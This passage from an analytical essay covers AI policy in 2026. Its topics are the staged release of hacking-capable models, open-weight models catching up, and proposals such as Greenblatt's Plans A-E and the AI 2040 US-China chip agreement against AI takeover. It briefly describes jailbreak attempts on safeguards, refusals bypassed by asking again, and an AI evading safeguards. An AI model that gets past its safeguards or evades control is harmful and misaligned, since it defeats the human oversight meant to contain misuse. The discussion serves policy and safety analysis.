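Anthropic withheld models of this class from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which is more capable than Mythos Preview's public predecessors. Its classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and a weaker model answers those requests instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the restrictions on hacking.

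Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. Fable 5 came out only a week later. Anthropic may well have been finishing the safeguards when it published the paper, and it says testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking them. Entrants in a public contest had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request, although Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a short trial.

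On 12 June the American government barred all foreigners from using the two new models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the demonstration Anthropic saw had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned at the end of the month. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled, whereas no government could have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

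The Chinese company Z.ai soon had such a model. In August it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at hacking that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested it. Two weeks is about as long as a maintainer needs to fix one serious flaw. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. But Epoch AI had already concluded that leading models score too close to the maximum on CyberGym for it to distinguish between them. GLM-5.3 was behind on a harder test of building exploits.

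Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier on hacking by six to seven months in October 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months using an earlier Z.ai model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has widened since July.

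If open-weight models trail the best models by six to seven months, anyone could download one as capable as Mythos Preview by October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so if open-weight developers improve at a steady pace and do not make a similar leap, they will catch up only around May or June 2027. In June 2026, Anthropic guessed that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, which falls in the same range.

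Attackers do not have to wait for that. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. This is the most worrying step between a fix and its installation, and an open-weight model could do it less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

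Many more people matter at that point. In June about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's unrestricted model or were about to get it, and Anthropic could watch for misuse and cut any of them off. Suppose that meant 10,000 users, and that one person in 100,000 would launch a major attack if given the means. The expected number of attackers is then 0.1. If a million people download an equally capable model, the expected number is 10, and nobody can cut them off. Chip export controls may slow down the next Chinese model, but they don't stop people from using one they already have.

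Training a model to refuse is little help either. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight model occasionally refused a hacking task, but that asking again was enough to get past the refusal. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Preparing everyone else

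Anthropic started by choosing a few defenders under the Glasswing arrangement. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for defence. To try to equip many more defenders, it replaced Glasswing in October with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued for this kind of policy a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they think people can handle most of its dangers through resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands.

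- Training a model of any given ability gets cheaper, so more and more people can do it. Keeping it from all of them would eventually take intrusive surveillance.
- A model often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. An email that a thief uses for fraud may look like ordinary marketing, and the email provider, who sees where it came from and how many people received it, is better placed to stop it.
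- Relying on a few guarded models makes society fragile. If one leaks, people who never had to build defences face it all at once.

Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. The restriction on models like Mythos Preview was always going to be temporary, and its value depended on what defenders did in the meantime. Installing updates promptly also works like Brooks's inner wall on Anarchia. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* even expresses hope that defenders can now win decisively, after years of rough stalemate with attackers. Once Mozilla removes a flaw from Firefox, it is gone for good, so the same search should find fewer flaws each time, provided new code is no worse.

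But Mozilla has skilled staff and a browser that updates itself. Resilience requires the least prepared organisations to become reasonably competent, and an elite project reaches those organisations last. The programmer who blogs as jyn likewise thinks that advanced models can find and fix the flaws in time and that getting the fixes installed is the hard part.

Critics of the resilience argument also reply that some harms are too fast or too large to learn from. A company that loses its data to hackers can often restore a copy, and its competitors can learn from the attack. A new disease gives people much less chance to recover and learn. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first large Western countries authorised a vaccine in record time that December. A deadlier germ could have killed a great many people in those eleven months. Nick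 Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that atomic bombs had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Even if only a tiny share of people were malicious, they could then have destroyed city after city, and no recovery planning would have saved a modern society.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a ban on dangerous models would fail in that world too, and that it is better to guard the later steps, for example by checking who orders synthetic DNA. That seems right as long as the later steps exist and somebody controls them. Guarding them doesn't help much against an AI system that is trying to evade these safeguards, a danger Narayanan and Kapoor consider more speculative than other writers do.

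For hacking, a delay and broad resilience work well together. If a fix is ready on the first day, Verizon's figures suggest that a six-month delay gives organisations time to install it in about four-fifths of cases. If the fix takes three months to write, only three months remain to install it, and between a fifth and a half of cases would still be unpatched when the delay ends. More maintainers and faster updates would therefore make each month that a developer withholds a model more useful. Where nobody can adapt to the danger, a six-month delay only postpones it, and somebody would have to keep every developer from releasing such a model for as long as the danger lasts.

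## A proposed agreement between two governments

No single developer can keep all the others from releasing a dangerous model. Governments might manage it, but at least two would have to take part, because both the United States and China have frontier developers. People who worry about AI have worked out in some detail what an agreement between the two might look like. Very few people would have to sign it, which should appeal to anyone who hopes a competent minority can be enough, but keeping it going for a decade would take many more.

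### Five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, sorts responses to the danger of AI takeover by how much political will they need. He also describes a Plan E, for a world in which almost nobody makes an effort. The plans can be read as a scale from broad competence to narrow.

| Plan | Who has to act well | Time for safety work | What it gives up compared with the plan above |
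| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Rival governments together | About 10 years | |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | The rival's consent to wait |
| C | The leaders of the leading company | 2 to 9 months | The state's power over other developers |
| D | A small team inside a company | No lead, only some computing power | The leaders' willingness to spend their lead |
| E | Hardly anyone | None | The team |

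Each step down from Plan A to Plan D needs fewer willing people and leaves them less time. The step from A to B loses the most years, because a rival that has not agreed to wait will eventually catch up. Under Plan C, a company can use its lead to be cautious but cannot make a competitor do the same. Under Plan D, even the company's leaders won't wait, and the safety staff are in roughly the position of Shlegeris's ten people.

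Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, given how likely he considers each plan. If a campaigner raises the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan E by one percentage point, the risk of takeover falls by about 0.7 percentage points. An engineer who can reduce the risk by more than that inside a company should probably stay there.

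### How Plan A would work

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has written Plan A out year by year. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. The group calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction. The group wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make years of progress in months.

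The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat, and that it has three parts.

- The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. They tell the factories to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors.
- They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
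- They move the chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other side install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

Once each government can see what the other is doing, they set a shared ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. Existing companies keep training and selling models below the ceiling, but they have to publish their research. When the ceiling reaches about the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, the two governments hold it there until researchers have solved alignment.

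The plan needs few signatures because few organisations can make the chips. A handful of companies design them, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and a few companies own the factories that can produce them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. A government that tried to control AI through software would instead have to watch everyone with a computer.

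An agreement with few members also lasts longer. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Kokotajlo's group estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The chance would be the same if each of the two governments had an independent 3.2% chance of wrecking it every year. With ten such governments, it would be 96%.

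Other countries still matter. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all help make chips, and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees before accepting rules written in Washington and Beijing. Alexander describes them as tightly controlled client states. That may be true of some of them in a crisis, but they would have plenty of time to object before one.

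### Why only a decade or two

Kokotajlo's group does not expect the agreement to last, so it wants to act quickly while the agreement holds. Arms agreements have a mixed record. The treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

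Undiscovered chips are another reason to hurry. If China hid 1.5% of the total and secretly trained a military AI on them, the open projects would have about 66 times as much computing power, so the secret project would progress slowly. The group calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Progress in chips and software also limits such an agreement, because training a model of a given ability takes less hardware each year. If that amount halved every year, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 100 could be hidden in an ordinary basement. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that better AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

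Smuggling gives some idea of how hard the last few chips would be to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), in breach of American export controls. The central estimate would be about a third of the country's computing power. Sales records for these chips mostly lead to a buyer who no longer has them, so the records don't help find chips that somebody has already hidden.

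The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A because the plan would let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. Old chips also matter less as new ones accumulate. If the world's computing power doubled every year, the share from chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would fall to a sixteenth of its original size by the end of 2029. The 98.5% figure becomes more believable the sooner governments start counting chips.

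Kokotajlo estimates that the first set of monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre. But inspections cannot start yet. Friedman notes that many of the necessary systems do not exist, and that the group's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

### A wise government by assumption

In the scenario, Chinese leaders act as the group thinks they really would, and cheat when that benefits them, while the American government makes only good choices. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Such a story can show that a solution exists, but it isn't evidence that a few experts could get a real government to adopt it.

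Kokotajlo himself is not optimistic about that. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and he gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Friedman reports that the individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%. Timewell (2026) reports that they consider Plan D the most likely, at 25–50%.

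Friedman mainly objects that an American president cannot simply order all this. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. He thinks Plan A assumes that America can command industry as China does and that China is as open to auditors as America is, when neither country has both traits.

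A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made a similar point with a hypothetical story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. The American regulator has only 200 staff, some of whom joined because they care about fish near an offshore data centre. By the time the regulator works out that the method may make models more deceptive, companies in several countries have copied it, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other leaders over a technical score. The reader doubts that this kind of regulation could slow research by more than half. He trusts governments much more to control factories and chips, which are physical objects.

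That seems right to me as a general matter of how much competence a rule demands

: an ordinary inspector can count chips, but only an expert can judge a new training method.

Kokotajlo compares the plan to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted and spied on each other, but their staffs were constantly in touch about who would do what. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government working together in the same way. A handful of people could start this, but both governments would need many capable officials to run it.

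He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American research would slow Chinese research too, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. The president would not have to win over Congress and Beijing at the same time. But the United States would have to restrict its own companies before China had promised anything, which American politicians have so far been very reluctant to do.

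### Would both sides accept it?

Friedman doubts that any version of the agreement would suit both governments. Plan A lets Chinese companies read American research and catch up, which Washington would hate. Beijing would see a version that preserved the American lead as containment. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that a deal acceptable to both would be hard to find, but replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until shortly before they were signed.

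China may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A confident country might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. One of the scenario's authors answered that whichever side is behind has more reason to want a deal, so America would become keener if China caught up. That is a fair reply, but neither side will be keen if both expect to win.

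The same critic objects that the scenario hardly explains how the governments would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery in 2031, and the president calls Xi Jinping. They threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The author replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea, and that improvising with full information would still be better than what happens now. The critic thinks governments would refuse to sign without clearer rules, because each would be giving the other the power to wreck its economy.

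The plan gives each government the power to destroy the other's data centres if it cheats. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains why the plan needs this threat. The number of chips would keep growing during the pause, making computing power about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

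Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would deter the honest side from punishing the cheat, because the honest side would lose its own data centres in return. The honest side would be tempted to join the race instead. Davidson would rather freeze the number of chips at first and let software improve slowly, since governments can add chips later much more easily than they can destroy them. Kokotajlo's group prefers to add chips because a secret project can copy better software but not a data centre. Davidson is unsure which is safer, but still thinks Plan A would lower the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

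Other critics fear their own governments more than China. Inspectors who can see what the chips are doing might also be able to read what people ask their AI systems, which by the 2030s could include almost everything a business or a political campaign does. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about it. He added that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private.

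### The case for stopping completely

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposing that countries halt dangerous AI development until it can go ahead without catastrophic risks. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips to enforce the limit, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. The researchers admit that the agreement would have drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

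The proposal differs sharply from Yudkowsky's claim in 2021 that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody from building AGI. It also relies less on technical brilliance than Plan A, which requires solving alignment before the agreement breaks down. Soares thinks people who work on alignment with the help of AI systems will probably settle on wrong answers and then refuse to believe evidence that they should stop. He calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but mainly hopes that attempting it would frighten leaders into a full halt.

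Kokotajlo's group includes a halt in its scenario as Plan S, which one of the authors wrote might be better than Plan A. Their main worry is that a halt would also break down eventually, leaving the world where it started. A reader suggested preventing this by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, which he thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The author agreed that this was plausibly as good as Plan A, but said that in a world with hardly any chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 would give its owner a much bigger advantage.

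The choice depends largely on how people expect to use the time. Ten years of help from expert-level AI is worth a lot if it is trustworthy, and very little if Soares is right. A long halt is worth more if societies become wiser on their own. The reader who wanted to destroy the factories hopes that the great powers of 2126 will get on as well as France and Germany do now.

### What the governments have agreed

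Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

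The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

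The promise to keep humans involved in the decision may not mean much, because an officer who approves an AI's list of targets in ten seconds is involved. It would also be very hard to verify. None of the announcements includes a limit on how capable AI may become, a count of chips or a provision for inspections. An incident channel could still be useful, because two governments that warn each other about an escaped AI system are less likely to mistake it for an attack. Officials who talk regularly might also find it easier to negotiate a larger agreement later.

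A new American rule on chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese developers had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires a licence for such chips if the data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Export controls are the reverse of joint control, since the United States is using its hold over the chip supply to slow China. China will probably respond by making more of its own chips, which would weaken that hold. But officials who enforce the controls have to learn where advanced chips are and who uses them, and Plan A would need the same knowledge. The controls would also give the United States something to offer in a negotiation. Friedman has doubts about Plan A, but he thinks relief from export controls in return for specific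 commitments could be worthwhile.

### Whether the public can supply the will

Americans are much more worried about AI than their government's policy suggests. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

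Growing concern may have helped put AI on the September summit's agenda, though Trump told reporters that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. So far the public has got steps that don't require either side to give up any capability, much as Nixon's critics got an end to germ weapons but not to tear gas.

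The polls also measured concern about the danger rather than support for the remedy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or to a fall in the stock market when the government announces a pause. An agreement signed in 2029 would face presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. If each winner had an 80% chance of keeping it, there would be a 64% chance that both did. By then, in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government is relying on a generous payment to every citizen to keep people content.

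American voters can put pressure on only one of the two governments. Xi does not face an election, and a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia were more excited about AI than people in North America. He may have his own reasons to fear losing control of AI, but American polls are unlikely to persuade him.

A reader of *AI 2040* thinks public anger might lead to a government takeover of the AI companies instead of an agreement, because the simplest proposal will win if candidates compete to sound tough on AI. A takeover would give a president control of the most powerful AI without slowing its development, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues warned about.

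Still, political will can appear suddenly. Mowshowitz points to the pandemic, when governments closed much of the economy and handed out trillions of dollars, which hardly anyone would have believed a few months earlier. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure whether superintelligence is near, suggests that people who disagree about the danger should agree now on what would change their minds, such as unemployment above 25%, and promise to consider a slowdown if it happens. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because AI has already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction.

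Alexander hopes that a plan will be ready when a crisis comes, and Kokotajlo has begun to present his to politicians, testifying to the Senate on 30 September. A small group can do much of this preparation, including building and testing the monitoring equipment, without waiting for public support. If the equipment isn't ready when voters demand an agreement, leaders may sign one that nobody can check, as they did with biological weapons in 1972.
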